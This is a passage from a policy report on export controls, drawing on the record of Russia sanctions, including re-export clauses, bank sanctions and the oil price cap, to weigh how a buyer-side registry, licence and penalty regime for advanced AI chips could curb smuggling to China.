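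Customs services worldwide use the same codes, so an official in Kazakhstan can look for these goods without being able to tell chips apart. The European Commission's *List of Common High Priority Items* (2023) recommends the list to exporters for due diligence and to customs officers in partner countries. But the codes are broad, and some cover mostly civilian goods, such as smartphones.

The EU also makes exporters obtain a promise from the buyer. Contracts for the listed electronics, firearms and some aviation goods must contain a "no re-export to Russia" clause. New contracts have needed one since 20 March 2024, and older contracts since the start of 2025. According to the European Commission's *"No re-export to Russia" clause* (2024), exporters should not sell to a foreign buyer that refuses the clause.

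In the Commission's model wording, the buyer promises not to sell the goods to Russia, directly or indirectly. It must also monitor later resellers, do its best to stop them from selling to Russia, and answer the exporter's questions about compliance within two weeks. If the buyer breaks the promise, the exporter can end the contract and claim a penalty, the size of which is left blank in the model. An exporter that learns of a breach must report it to its national authorities.

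Like an end-user certificate for arms, a "No Russia clause" depends on somebody checking it, and the seller who has to check wants to keep its customer. Suppose a German firm sells €1 million of microchips to a trader in Istanbul, with a 25% penalty for resale to Russia. If the trader can resell them to Moscow for €1.5 million, it gains €500,000 and risks losing €250,000. The German firm would also have to discover the resale and take the trader to court. CMS's *Obligation to include a "No Russia clause" in supply agreements* warns that model clauses conflict with German law on standard contract terms, so the firm might lose.

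Exporters don't need the clause for buyers in 11 partner countries, including Switzerland and the United States, or for contracts with foreign public authorities, though they must report those contracts. The United States has a voluntary counterpart. According to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Best Practices to Prevent High-Priority Items From Being Diverted*, BIS offers exporters a sample certification form for customers who want goods under nine of the codes.

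### How Russia found new suppliers

Russia had rebuilt most of its supply of the listed electronics before the EU made the clause compulsory. The best evidence comes from the KSE Institute, a research centre at the Kyiv School of Economics. Bilousova, Hilgenstock and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges of Export Controls Enforcement*, used records of individual transactions from Russian customs. They looked at 45 of the codes, which they call battlefield goods:

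| Period | Average imports per month |
|---|---|
| January 2021 to February 2022 | $1.04 billion |
| March to July 2022 | $565 million |
| August to December 2022 | $1.04 billion |
| January to October 2023 | $932 million |

Imports fell by nearly half, recovered within months, and in 2023 were only about 10% lower than before the sanctions. (The study also gives a total of $8.77 billion for the ten months of 2023, which would make the fall about 16%.) Imports of a wider set of components important to Russian industry recovered less and were still down 29%.

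Russia still got many Western goods, but by new routes. Companies headquartered in the countries that imposed the controls made at least 44% of the battlefield goods, yet less than 5% of them left for Russia from those countries. Sellers in mainland China accounted for 38% of the trade, Hong Kong 31% and Turkey 7%. The second-largest seller was a Swiss company, although Swiss buyers are exempt from the EU's clause. The goods also included $91 million of equipment from Super Micro, the server builder at the centre of the largest chip-smuggling case. Bilousova and colleagues warn that such trade is not necessarily illegal, because the controls have exemptions.

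*Latest developments in Russian imports of sanctioned technology products* (Simola, 2023) also found that China was by far the largest supplier. Exports to Russia from Central Asia and the Caucasus had grown sharply, but from a small base.

*Trade Sanctions* (Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues, 2025) is more positive about the controls. It compares all the goods that 35 countries banned with goods they still allowed, before and after the invasion. Russia's imports of banned goods from the countries that had banned them fell by 55% relative to other imports. Imports of the same products from friendlier countries, such as China and Turkey, rose by nearly 150%, but this made up for only about half of the loss. Total imports of the banned products therefore fell by 27% through 2023.

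Russian customs forms record where goods were made as well as where they were shipped from. About two-thirds of the increase in imports from friendlier countries was rerouted goods made in the sanctioning countries. Still, Russian companies that had relied on the banned imports lost about 14% of their revenue because of the controls, and those in science and technology lost about 20%.

Newer figures from the KSE Institute show a much larger fall in imports of the listed electronics. In *Russian CHP Imports Tracker*, Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock (2026) find that imports fell by more than half for an extended period, and that about three-quarters now come from China. But they use what other countries report selling to Russia, because Russian records after 2023 are incomplete. Those countries have a reason to hide sales that could bring American sanctions, and the United Arab Emirates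 reports no product-level figures. Risinger and colleagues say their method undercounts the trade.

The true fall is therefore probably smaller than the new figures suggest. CSIS's *The Russia Playbook Meets the Cuba Problem* concludes that total imports of sensitive goods largely recovered within a year, which fits the Russian records better. Nobody outside Russia has good enough data to settle the question for the years after 2023.

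### What changed when banks came under threat

On 22 December 2023, President Biden authorised sanctions on foreign banks that handle significant transactions for Russia's military industry. His national security advisor, Jake Sullivan, warned that supporters of the war risked "losing access to the US financial system" (Tandon, 2023, *U.S. Starts Targeting Banks That Help Russian War in Ukraine*). In June 2024 the US Treasury extended the threat to dealings with all Russian entities under its sanctions, including the large banks Sberbank and VTB, according to Global Trade Review's *US fires secondary sanctions warning to trade banks*.

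A bank can't close and reopen as a new company as easily as an Istanbul trader can, and most international banks need dollars every day. The penalty can also apply to a bank that didn't know what it was financing, so a trader's false promise became a risk to the bank, which could stop the payment. The Bell's *Russian banks squeezed as Washington tightens sanctions* reports that banks responded by demanding more documents from clients and refusing some business.

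Turkey's exports to Russia fell quickly, dropping by a third in the first quarter of 2024, according to Mind.ua's *Threat of secondary US sanctions cuts off Russia's foreign trade*, which relays a Financial Times report. Its exports of goods with military uses to Russia and neighbouring countries, including Kazakhstan, Azerbaijan and Georgia, fell by 40%, to $93 million, so exporters had not simply rerouted the goods through those three countries.

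India is the most striking case. In 2023, it sold Russia $1 million to $10 million a month of the list's third-tier electronics, such as navigation equipment and digital cameras. In July 2024, a senior US Treasury official reportedly wrote to the Indian Banks' Association to warn it about such trade. Monthly sales reached $137 million in August, then fell to $7 million in September. Risinger and colleagues attribute the fall largely to the threat of sanctions. The delay after the warning is plausible if traders were completing deals they had already arranged, though a single abrupt fall can't rule out other causes.

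The effect on China was weaker. China's larger banks stopped accepting yuan payments from Russian companies in April 2024, but by May Russian companies were making arrangements with smaller ones, according to GIS Reports' *Secondary sanctions may imperil U.S. financial leadership*. Trade fell sharply and then began to recover. China has more than 4,500 regional banks, and many of them probably do too little business in dollars to fear losing it. bne IntelliNews' *Russia dumping the dollar for the yuan is an imperfect sanctions fix* adds that a payment once handled by one Russian and one foreign bank might now involve as many as five others.

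CSIS doubts that the threat reduced the trade as much as these cases suggest. In its data, Turkish sales of sensitive goods fell through 2023 and 2024 while Indian sales rose, and other countries followed. Total sales through such intermediaries declined, but the timing only loosely matched particular sanctions. The collapse in Indian sales is compatible with CSIS's objection, since the United States could close one route at a time and still leave Russia the route through China.

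What a company stands to lose also matters outside banking. *To Comply or Not to Comply*, a study of supply chains in neutral countries, found that firms that exported more to the sanctioning countries complied more, while firms that bought more inputs from them rerouted more goods to Russia. This is a problem for AI chip controls because most of the relevant buyers depend on American suppliers rather than American customers. Such a company has access to chips that it could lose, but the same access lets it smuggle them, so the threat to cut off supply will restrain it only if it expects to get caught.

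The threat to banks also has to be maintained. In August 2025, *Dropping the Baton*, a report by the Democratic minority staff of the Senate Banking and Foreign Relations Committees, complained that new US sanctions on Russia had stopped. The staff had a political reason to complain, but the think tank CEPA also says US sanctions have slowed to a trickle.

### What Russia pays

Russia pays Chinese suppliers far more for the listed goods than their other customers do, but a high price is only weak evidence that the controls work. Risinger and Hilgenstock (2026), in *Russian CHP Imports Tracker*, put the premium at about 300% in 2025, or about four times the price other customers paid. Across all suppliers, Russia's premium over world prices was below 50% for most of the war.

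The two figures can both be right because they compare Russia's price with different baselines. Suppose China sells a component for $10 to most customers and $40 to Russia, while the world average is $30. Russia pays 300% more than China's other customers, but only 33% more than the world average. Russia already paid China a premium in 2021, which suggests it may also buy better versions of the same product.

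The premium doubled in 2023, when China began to sell much more of these goods to Russia. This happened before the bank order of December 2023, and the premium did not jump after the order. Risinger and Hilgenstock make no claim about causes, and their results depend heavily on how they treat extreme prices. Russia's growing dependence on one country seems to explain the premium better than any particular sanction does.

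### Promises about the price of oil

The oil price cap relies on promises about price. In December 2022 the G7 countries, the EU and Australia barred their companies from shipping, insuring or financing Russian crude sold above $60 a barrel. They wanted Russia to keep exporting oil but earn less from it, so continued exports don't mean the cap has failed. Their leverage came from the International Group of P&I Clubs, an association of mutual insurers that covers most of the world's tankers.

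A trader that buys the oil sees the price and keeps the invoice. The shipowner usually sees neither, so it gets a signed attestation from the trader that the oil cost no more than the cap, and the insurer gets one from the shipowner. A shipowner or insurer that collects the right documents in good faith is protected if someone further up the chain lied. Of the three, only the trader necessarily knows the real price, and it often has the least to lose.

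The weakness soon became apparent. In October 2023 the US Treasury sanctioned the owners of two tankers that it said had used American services while carrying Russian crude priced above $75 a barrel. That December the governments began requiring a new attestation for each cargo. They also let shipowners and insurers ask for a breakdown of costs such as freight, because a seller could keep the oil's stated price low and overcharge for the voyage.

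Recent prices give reason to doubt some attestations that Russian oil sold within the price cap. *Russian Oil Tracker* (Dodonov, Hilgenstock and colleagues, 2026) reports that Urals, Russia's main export crude, averaged about $57 a barrel in July 2026, well above the lower cap that the EU now applies. Yet tankers with International Group insurance carried 32% of Russia's seaborne crude that month. Some of those cargoes may have sold for less than the average or been subject to a different country's cap, so the figures don't prove that anyone lied. But an insurer with only an attestation has little means of checking the price.

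Many sellers avoid the promise by using a "shadow fleet" of tankers without International Group insurance, so no Western insurer asks about the price. Dodonov and colleagues count 154 such tankers that carried Russian oil in July 2026, 93% of them more than 15 years old. Owners can also register a ship in a different country. The share of the shadow fleet's crude carried under the Russian flag rose from 2% to 30% within a year.

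The insured ships carried 64% of the crude from Russia's Black Sea ports but only 8% from its Pacific ports, where the main grade cost about $67. One would expect this gap if Western insurers took the cap seriously, but the voyage from the Pacific ports to China is also short, which makes it easier to use old ships.

Governments have also put direct pressure on ships and sellers. According to the February edition of the tracker by Dodonov and colleagues, 140 of 621 tankers under sanctions in at least one Western jurisdiction loaded Russian oil in December 2025. When the United States sanctioned the oil companies Rosneft and Lukoil in October 2025, millions of barrels sat at sea without buyers, the Atlantic Council reports. In November the Indian refiner Reliance said one of its refineries would stop taking Russian crude, according to S&P Global (2026).

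But Russia rerouted its exports through smaller companies that were not under sanctions. By July 2026 India was importing 2.6 million barrels of Russian crude a day, the most since 2022. One company based in the United Arab Emirates sold 37% of Russia's crude exports in June. Large refiners avoided the sellers that the United States had named, but many then bought from sellers with new names.

Western governments also protect their own shipping industries. In July 2026 the EU agreed to let its companies keep transferring Russian liquefied gas between ships for delivery to other countries, instead of banning this from January 2027. Greece, one of the world's largest operators of gas tankers, had asked for the exemption, according to Ukraine's Ministry of Energy (2026).

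### Are AI servers easier to control?

AI servers should be easier to control than most of the electronics that Russia buys. A microcontroller may cost a few dollars and be used in both washing machines and missiles, and a trader can carry thousands in a suitcase. An eight-chip AI server costs hundreds of thousands of dollars and weighs more than 100 kilograms. Few companies make these servers, and most customers don't have the power supply to run many of them.

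Differences between the goods on the Russian list partly support this. Russia had trouble replacing its Western supplies of integrated circuits, which few companies make well. But it found new suppliers of bearings and other mechanical parts in countries such as Malaysia and Thailand, and Risinger and colleagues think its total imports of these parts have probably hardly fallen. Some of the apparent fall in imports of integrated circuits may be due to missing data, because most now come through Hong Kong, whose figures seem to leave out part of the trade.

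But size and cost are not enough. Computer-controlled machine tools are also expensive and heavy, yet they are the only group on the list whose imports into Russia have risen. China makes them and was willing to sell them at a large premium. China's own AI chips are weaker substitutes for Nvidia's, so a smuggler's customer has less choice than a Russian factory looking for a machine tool.

A bank's questions are also more useful when the sums are as large as those paid for AI servers. A company in Southeast Asia can't easily pay an American manufacturer hundreds of millions of dollars, the scale of the alleged Super Micro scheme, without a bank that deals in dollars. That bank could ask where the servers will run. It has less influence once a reseller has the servers, because a buyer in China can pay the reseller in yuan through a regional bank with no American business to lose.

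## How could a buyer-side regime for AI hardware be designed?

A buyer-side regime could require a basic record of every advanced AI chip and reserve heavier duties, such as licences, for resales and large purchases. This combination seems better than any single rule, because smugglers can use small orders, while an unsafe operator poses a greater risk the larger its data centre is. No government runs such a regime, but US rules contain parts of it, including a list of approved buyers in the United Arab Emirates.

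### Which purchases should count?

The regime first has to define the hardware, preferably by performance, since buyers can switch away from a named model. The definition should also cover chips built into larger machines. BIS's remote-access rule does this. According to Morrison Foerster, a company that knows of a forbidden use can't avoid the control by arguing that American chips make up only a small part of a foreign-made product.

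Choosing the quantity is harder, and existing and proposed thresholds differ by a factor of more than 100. BIS's limit on renting computing power to restricted companies is 12 million TPP, which equals 758 H100s. The AI Diffusion Rule would have made some buyers promise not to transfer chips, or rent them out, beyond 18 listed destinations. For orders above 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s, BIS would have had to receive the promise before the first shipment, according to JD Supra. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments should be able to halt the training of dangerous models. It mentions 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s at 16-bit precision, as a level at which a cluster might get closer scrutiny.

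A threshold meant for the largest training runs is far too high to stop smuggling, which can be profitable with a single server. But if every purchase triggers a full investigation, even a university buying one machine has to go through it. Any threshold also gives smugglers a reason to split their orders. The usual remedy is to add up purchases over a period and across companies with the same owner. Avellar and Grunewald suggest counting chips over 12 months for reports about customers, but they leave the number of chips blank.

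Officials would need to revise the threshold regularly. One reason to lower it is that better algorithms let developers build a model of a given ability with less computing power. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel adjust the limit when tests show that a model has matched the best earlier ones with less computing power. But officials would also have reason to raise the threshold as chips get faster, because a fixed TPP limit would cover increasingly small and ordinary purchases.

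Separating recording from checking could ease the problem. Every chip could go on a register, since noting a serial number takes little effort, and the heavier checking duties could start at a few hundred chips a year.

### Who is the buyer?

A leasing company may own a server, a cloud company may operate it in a landlord's building, and a customer in another country may rent its computing power. The simplest rule would bind whoever holds legal title, because that name is on the invoice. But a leasing company may never see the server, and a smuggler can easily put the title in the name of a front.

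BIS, as quoted by Holland & Knight, considers a chip to be "for an entity" if the entity is the purchaser "directly or indirectly", even when someone else takes delivery. Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) advises companies to ask who signed the contract and who ultimately benefits from the computing. This broad definition leaves smugglers fewer gaps, but it also requires several companies to investigate the same facts, and each may assume that another has done it.

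An importing state could instead name one registered holder for each chip, normally the company that operates it, and give the others narrower duties. The leasing company would report a sale or repossession. The landlord would report servers leaving the building. Landlords usually know when a truck takes 20 servers away, and they can see electricity use fall, even if they don't know what their tenants keep in locked racks.

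Cloud customers shouldn't count as buyers, since anyone who rented a chip, even briefly, would then have to register. The holder of the chips could identify these customers and keep the records, and be required to report only those who rent a lot. In a resale, the seller could remain responsible for the chips until the new holder confirms receipt. Resellers would then have a reason to check whether their customers are real, but they would need protection from customers who take delivery and never confirm it.

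### How much should the buyer have to do?

A duty to disclose ownership, location and use is the cheapest option and the least likely to drive honest companies away. Its obvious weakness is that officials may accept a false statement, because nobody has to check it before the chips move. Its defenders can reply that a false statement, once signed, is useful as evidence later.

A duty of reasonable care requires the buyer to investigate. Inside Government Contracts' *FAR Council Issues Notice of Proposed Rulemaking to Implement Prohibition on Acquisition* (2026) describes a proposed US rule that would bar certain semiconductors from government purchases and require companies selling electronics to the government to make a "reasonable inquiry" into whether their products contain them. The phrase is flexible enough for regulators to expect more of a large distributor than of a small shop. But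 a company may learn whether its inquiry was reasonable only after something has gone wrong, and a cautious one may refuse unfamiliar customers.

A government could reduce this uncertainty by publishing a minimum list of checks. Avellar and Grunewald's list for exporters in high-risk cases would suit resellers too. It includes the customer's registration number, directors, owners and their shares, as well as the intended use and the address where the chips will run. The reseller would check the names against sanctions lists and confirm the ownership. Smugglers could prepare for a published list, so the law should still require resellers to follow up on anything odd that the list doesn't cover.

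The strictest duty requires buyers to prove their innocence. It works best when the buyer has all the evidence, but it can punish an honest company for poor records. It also creates work for the government, which has to judge the proof. For example, chip designers who want approved status under the foundry rule must apply to a committee. In April 2026, BIS postponed one of that rule's deadlines in a notice due for publication four days before the deadline.

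Presuming guilt for every purchase would be excessive. The presumption would be easier to justify when chips are missing from a holder's inventory, because the holder controlled them and ought to know where they went. A company that had been burgled could rebut the presumption with a police report.

The advantage of an import licence is instead that an official reviews the purchase before the chips arrive. The official can still approve a convincing front company or delay a genuine data centre for months. Officials who can block a shipment worth millions may also attract bribes. Licences seem worth these drawbacks for large purchases, which are few enough for officials to examine properly.

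Honest buyers also need to know when they are safe from punishment. A safe harbour could protect a company that registered its chips, made the required checks and promptly reported anything suspicious, even if its customer turned out to be lying. Without one, companies may avoid whole countries, as manufacturers did with Congolese minerals. But protection that depends only on collecting signatures would reward companies for not looking further, the weakness of the attestations under the oil price cap. The company should have to check at least one important fact with someone other than the customer, such as the operator of the data centre where the servers will supposedly run.

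The response to a breach should depend on whether chips are missing. A holder that files a form late might receive a warning, while one with an unexplained shortfall could lose its right to buy more chips. Treating both alike would discourage companies from reporting their own mistakes.

### What records should travel with each chip?

Suppliers already send many chips with a warning about renting computing power to restricted companies. A company that passes the chips on must also give the warning, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). But sellers don't have to disclose a chip's history, so a second-hand buyer can receive the warning and still not know whether the chip is stolen or smuggled.

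A useful record could be short, containing the chip's serial number, the licence or exemption under which it was exported, its current holder and site, and the date of each transfer. The record could omit prices and the names of cloud customers, since competitors would learn a lot from them and they wouldn't help anyone find the chip.

Avellar and Grunewald want BIS to keep these details in a central registry of serial numbers and owners. BIS already has licence applications and export filings, but these show what companies have shipped over time, not what a data centre holds now. Its general record-keeping rules don't require inventory logs either. With a registry, BIS could work out which chips a company should have by subtracting those it transferred or scrapped from those it received. BIS could then ask to see chips chosen at random.

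Purchase reports would keep the balance up to date. In Avellar and Grunewald's proposal, exporters would upload a report on each large customer, and software would compare the reports with licences, shipping records and serial counts to flag any customer who had crossed the threshold without a report. But the proposal relies on exporters to report when a customer crosses the threshold, and some would not want to. If buyers also had to report the purchase to their own government, the exporter and the buyer would both have to hide it.

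A smuggler could attack the registry by copying a genuine serial number onto another chip. The registry would reveal the copy if two companies claimed the same number, but not if the smuggler used the number of a chip sitting in a warehouse. Avellar and Grunewald suggest a stronger check, in which a chip proves its identity with a secret key while it is switched on. That takes more time, so they would use it for doubtful cases.

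Recording repairs would be manageable. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips in which technicians replaced about 0.45% a year, so a company with 800 chips might have to update three or four entries annually. But a dishonest company could report working chips as scrap and sell them. Hendrycks and colleagues say that verifying that owners have really retired old chips is an AI security problem with no tidy technical solution.

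Designers would also have to choose between one global registry and many national ones. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a global registry, which would let a buyer anywhere look up a chip and make it harder for smugglers to exploit borders. However, it would show spies and saboteurs where the world's computing power is, and many governments wouldn't contribute to it. Avellar and Grunewald accept that even their BIS registry might not cover re-exports from every country. National registries could reveal less by exchanging only the serial numbers of chips that cross a border, but a chip could not be tracked while it was in a country without a registry.

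### Approving buyers in advance

Under the US Data Center Validated End User programme, which BIS started in 2024, BIS could vet a foreign data-centre operator once, and exporters could then ship chips to it without a separate licence for each order. In return, operators had to keep inventory logs and report to BIS every six months, as Avellar and Grunewald note.

This is a sensible use of limited staff, since a few operators buy a large share of the chips and officials can examine each of them closely. Operators also have a reason to comply, because they could lose a valuable approval. But a company that deceives BIS once can keep receiving chips, and an honest company may later change its owners or customers. Reports are also due only every six months, so servers that left the day after one report could be gone for almost that long before the next, and the operator writes the reports itself.

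BIS planned to link access to large clusters more closely to security. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* (2025) explains that under the AI Diffusion Rule, buyers and countries willing to accept "certain safety and security mitigations" would have received the most advanced models and the chips to train them. Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, but BIS announced two days earlier that it would not enforce it, so the security conditions were never properly tested. In November 2026 BIS also removed the Data Center Validated End User programme, according to Holland & Knight.

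A different list of approved buyers is still in use for the United Arab Emirates. Since July 2026, certain organisations there have been able to receive advanced AI chips without a licence. Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* (2026) lists UAE government agencies, the Abu Dhabi AI group G42 and its cloud business Core42, and eight American companies with their subsidiaries: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI.

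The two local companies are approved for only 270 days, after which they must become "U.S. companies" or apply to stay on the list. Mondaq's *Moving Up The Country Ladder* (2026) gives the expiry date as 6 April 2027, unless BIS acts sooner. A short approval makes officials reassess a buyer whose circumstances may have changed, but it is awkward for a company planning a data centre that will run for years.

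Other private companies in the UAE can ask BIS for approval. BIS weighs national security and foreign policy, including the applicant's ability to comply with the rules and its compliance record. National Law Review's *BIS Eases US Export Controls for UAE* (2026) calls the procedure "newly-established, but undefined". Without defined criteria, applicants can't tell in advance what they have to prove. Vague criteria let BIS consider facts that a checklist would miss, but they also make it hard for outsiders to tell whether a company won approval because of its security or its connections.

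The best feature of the UAE arrangement is how it deals with resale. The exemption applies only if the final recipient of the chips and all the end users are on the list. If Core42 ordered 100 servers and intended 20 of them for an unlisted company in Dubai, the exemption wouldn't cover those 20. Approved buyers also still have other duties, including, according to Legal 500, complying with the limit on renting computing power to restricted companies.

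G42 has also announced an assurance framework for Pax Silica, a US-led group of countries that cooperate on AI supply chains. Avellar and Grunewald say the framework is still being developed and is meant to make it clearer what customers use computing power for. An operator knows its own systems better than BIS does, so it may suggest checks that officials wouldn't think of. But G42 has a commercial interest in a standard it can meet. If BIS wants to rely on the framework, it should decide independently which facts the company must prove.

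### Could the conditions cover unsafe transfers?

There is no tested safety condition for buyers of AI chips. A government can require a buyer to lock its server rooms, identify its customers and protect model weights from theft. These are sensible precautions, and companies already take similar ones with other sensitive data, but nobody has shown that a buyer that takes them is less likely to end up hosting a dangerous project.

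Checks on what customers do are weaker than checks on where chips are. One option is to compare a customer's stated use with its line of business. Avellar and Grunewald give the example of a biology laboratory with unusually high computing use, which might be a warning sign or might only mean that the laboratory studies proteins. They rate the method's effectiveness as low because a capable group could set up or buy a company whose business explains the computing.

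An operator could also report how much computing each customer uses. It would multiply the number of chips by their peak speed, the share of that speed in use and the running time. Suppose a customer rents 640 H100s and runs each at 40% of its peak 16-bit speed of about 989 trillion operations per second. The customer would need around 15 months to perform 10^25 operations, a figure that Al Ramiah and colleagues mention as a possible first limit for a training run. These reports could identify someone training a very large model, but they would be much less useful for detecting a customer who ran an existing model for a week to plan an attack.

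There is still a case for safety conditions on buyers, because operators are most willing to accept them before they have their chips, and adding them years later would be difficult. The counterargument is that untested conditions cost small operators money, may make everyone feel safer than they are, and give officials a respectable excuse to favour companies they like.

A reasonable compromise would be to apply the conditions only to large operators at first and require them to report thefts and serious misuse. After a few years, the government could see which precautions had failed and drop those that made no difference. Until then, it should describe the conditions as security requirements and not certify any buyer as safe.

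### An order for 100 servers

Suppose a cloud company in Southeast Asia buys 100 servers from Taiwan, each with eight H200 chips, and installs them in its own data centre. A few months later it resells 20 of them to a local medical-imaging start-up, which is a front that plans to send them to China. At the asking price there in late October 2026, the 20 servers would sell for about $18 million.

US law generally requires a BIS licence to import the chips into Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore or Thailand, and another to resell them there, because the rule also covers transfers within those countries. The table shows what local law could add.

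| Duty | The cloud company as buyer of 100 | The cloud company as reseller of 20 | The customs office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Registers the serial numbers, site, owners and use | Reports the sale and the start-up's name | Compares the serial numbers with the declaration and releases the servers |
| Reasonable care | Also checks where the servers came from and whether they left Taiwan lawfully | Checks the start-up's owners, business, premises and power supply before delivery | Releases the servers but can ask for the evidence |
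| Import licence | Obtains a licence before shipment | Needs approval only if the law also covers resale | Releases the servers only against a valid licence and records the quantity |

Under the disclosure duty, the start-up also has to register, and it gives the address of a rented office. The cloud company doesn't have to question the address, but an official who reads the form might, since 20 servers need about 200 kilowatts, far more than an ordinary small office can supply. If the start-up can register after delivery, though, the servers may have left the country before the official sees the form. Customs has no reason for suspicion when the 100 servers arrive, because the importer is genuine. Its next chance to catch the diversion comes when the 20 leave, probably under a false label.

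Under a duty of reasonable care, the cloud company is the first to notice that the buyer is a front with only a rented office, because it has to ask for the lease and the power contract before it hands over the servers. A more careful front would rent space in a real data centre for a few months and show that contract. The cloud company might believe it, or might choose not to ask more because it wants the sale. The duty does not make it easier for customs to detect a front.

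An import licence could be less effective than reasonable care in this case. The official who examines the application finds a real company with a building and enough power for 100 servers, and correctly grants the licence. The false end user appears only at the resale. If the licence covers only imports, no official checks the start-up, and the cloud company may think the government has already done the checking. The law would have to require approval for the resale too, so that an official could call the data centre where the start-up claims to have space. That requirement would also delay honest resales.

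A quantity threshold could create the same gap. With a threshold of 12 million TPP, the original order of 800 chips would need a licence because it totals 12.7 million, but the resale of 160 chips would not, because it totals only 2.5 million. Resales therefore need a much lower threshold than first purchases, or no threshold at all when the chips were imported under a licence.

If the servers disappear anyway, the registry shows that the start-up was the last holder of 160 particular chips, and its directors have to explain where the chips are. The cloud company keeps its safe harbour if it made the checks and reported the sale. Officials can mark the serial numbers as missing, which would warn an honest buyer in Jakarta or Berlin, but the intended customer in China would have little reason to look them up.

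## Can buyers' duties be enforced without inspectors?

Governments can detect a good deal of cheating by buyers without sending inspectors into data centres. They can compare trade records, trace owners, reward informants and use a chip's signals to estimate where it is. But they still need investigators to follow up on what they find, and penalties that smugglers can't escape by closing a company.

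### How large must the penalty be?

The penalty needed to deter smuggling depends on the chance of getting caught. Let G be the smuggler's gain on a server that gets through, p the probability that the authorities catch the smuggler, and F the penalty if they do. On average the smuggler makes (1 − p) × G − p × F per server, so smuggling is profitable only if F is less than G × (1 − p) / p.

Take a gain of $500,000 per server. The figure is only illustrative, but it is below the gap of nearly $700,000 between the asking price of an H200 server in China in late 2026 and the licensed price of its chips. If p is 10%, F must exceed $500,000 × 0.9 / 0.1, or $4.5 million. The necessary penalty falls quickly as detection improves:

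| Probability of detection | Penalty needed per server |
|---|---|
| 2% | $24.5 million |
| 10% | $4.5 million |
| 25% | $1.5 million |
| 50% | $500,000 |
| 80% | $125,000 |

Nobody knows the true value of p. Epoch assumes in its smuggling estimate that about a quarter of diversion comes to light, but it counts press reports as well as indictments, and a press report harms a smuggler much less than a conviction. If only two in five of the known cases ended in a penalty, p would again be 10%.

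Confiscation counts towards F but isn't enough by itself. In October 2026 Malaysian customs officers seized 30 servers worth about $12.2 million, according to the Associated Press's *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026). That is about $407,000 per server, less than a tenth of the $4.5 million.

Shell companies weaken F because a court can't collect money a company doesn't have. Suppose a shell has $50,000 in the bank and has already shipped the servers. A judge may fine it $4.5 million, but its owners lose only $50,000, so smuggling is profitable unless p is above 91%. The law therefore has to reach the people behind the company, for example by making directors personally liable. A government could also require a deposit before a new company receives its first servers, although honest start-ups would have to borrow the money.

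Good records also raise the penalty. A broker who makes 12 shipments, each with an independent 10% risk of detection, has a 28% chance of never getting caught. If investigators who catch one shipment can trace the earlier ones through a register, each new shipment puts the broker at risk of a penalty for all of them.

In England and Wales, the government tried to deter metal theft through the buyers. When metal prices rose in the 2000s, thieves took copper cable from railways and lead from church roofs and sold it to scrap dealers. From 2012 police asked dealers to identify their sellers, and a 2013 law required dealers to get a licence, verify each seller's name and address, and keep records. Kirchmaier, Machin, Sandi and Witt (2020), in *Prices, Policing and Policy*, find that thefts rose and fell with metal prices, as the formula would predict for a change in G. But they also find that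 prices don't explain all of the later fall in thefts, and they attribute part of it to the changes in policing and policy.

This is encouraging for buyers' duties, but the scrap rules did involve inspectors. Police and council officers may enter a licensed yard and examine its records. The dealers were also in the same country as the thieves, whereas the final buyer of a smuggled chip is usually in China.

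### Gaps in the trade figures

One cheap way to look for smuggling is to compare one country's recorded exports with its partner's recorded imports. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to a September 2026 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Epoch finds the pattern consistent with about $3 billion of chips smuggled to China through Malaysia.

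A smuggler could easily leave such a gap. Importing the servers into China may be legal if the importer pays the tariff, so the smuggler has little reason to lie to Chinese customs. The smuggler has good reason to lie in Malaysia, because an honest declaration would reveal the destination and, since July 2025, the need for a permit. The 30 servers that Malaysian officers seized had arrived from another Asian country, falsely declared as electrical components, and were about to leave for a third country.

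The missing $3.2 billion would buy nearly 8,000 servers at $407,000 each. With eight chips in each server, that would be about 63,000 chips, or a seventh of the chips Epoch thinks smugglers moved in those two years. This assumes that every missing server was an expensive AI machine, which the trade figures can't confirm.

There are also innocent explanations for the gap. China generally records imports by the country where goods were made, while an exporting country records where it thinks they are going. If a factory in Penang sells a server to a distributor in Singapore that resells it to Shanghai, China may record an import from Malaysia while Malaysia records an export to Singapore. Goods that only pass through a free-trade zone may not appear in Malaysia's export figures. Companies can classify the same machine as a server in one country and as computer parts in the other, and a shipment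 that leaves in December may arrive in January. Differences in timing and freight costs are unlikely to explain a sixfold gap, but trade through a third country might explain much of it.

Such gaps often have other causes, as trade between the United States and China shows. *China's Customs BoP Gap Is Not a Customs Problem*, from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), notes that trade through Hong Kong traditionally made American import figures higher than China's export figures. More recently, the American figures have been lower. Liberty Street Economics, the blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, attributes part of the present gap to importers who under-report imports from China, and finds that the gap grew by another $25 billion in one year. Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out, so a small gap doesn't prove that traders reported honestly. From 2018 to 2024 the total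 gap between the two countries was only 1.3%, a figure that CFR thinks "conceals as much as it reveals".

Officials can therefore use trade totals to decide which route to investigate, but they need individual customs declarations to identify a company. C4ADS found that some valuable shipments of chips had no recorded weight, freight or insurance, and that others had suspiciously round values, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. One Hong Kong company traded $8.7 million of chips in one day in March 2025, shortly before the United States tightened its rules. These signs don't prove a crime, but customs officers can use them to draw up a short list of shipments to open.

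Malaysian officers at the airport seized 72 servers in June 2026, as well as the 30 in October, and have linked one network to more than $25 million of seizures in at least five cases, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips*. That amount is less than 1% of the gap in the trade figures. The two amounts cover different years, so the percentage isn't a detection rate, but it suggests that catching servers as they leave will not be enough.

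### Who owns the buyer, and who paid?

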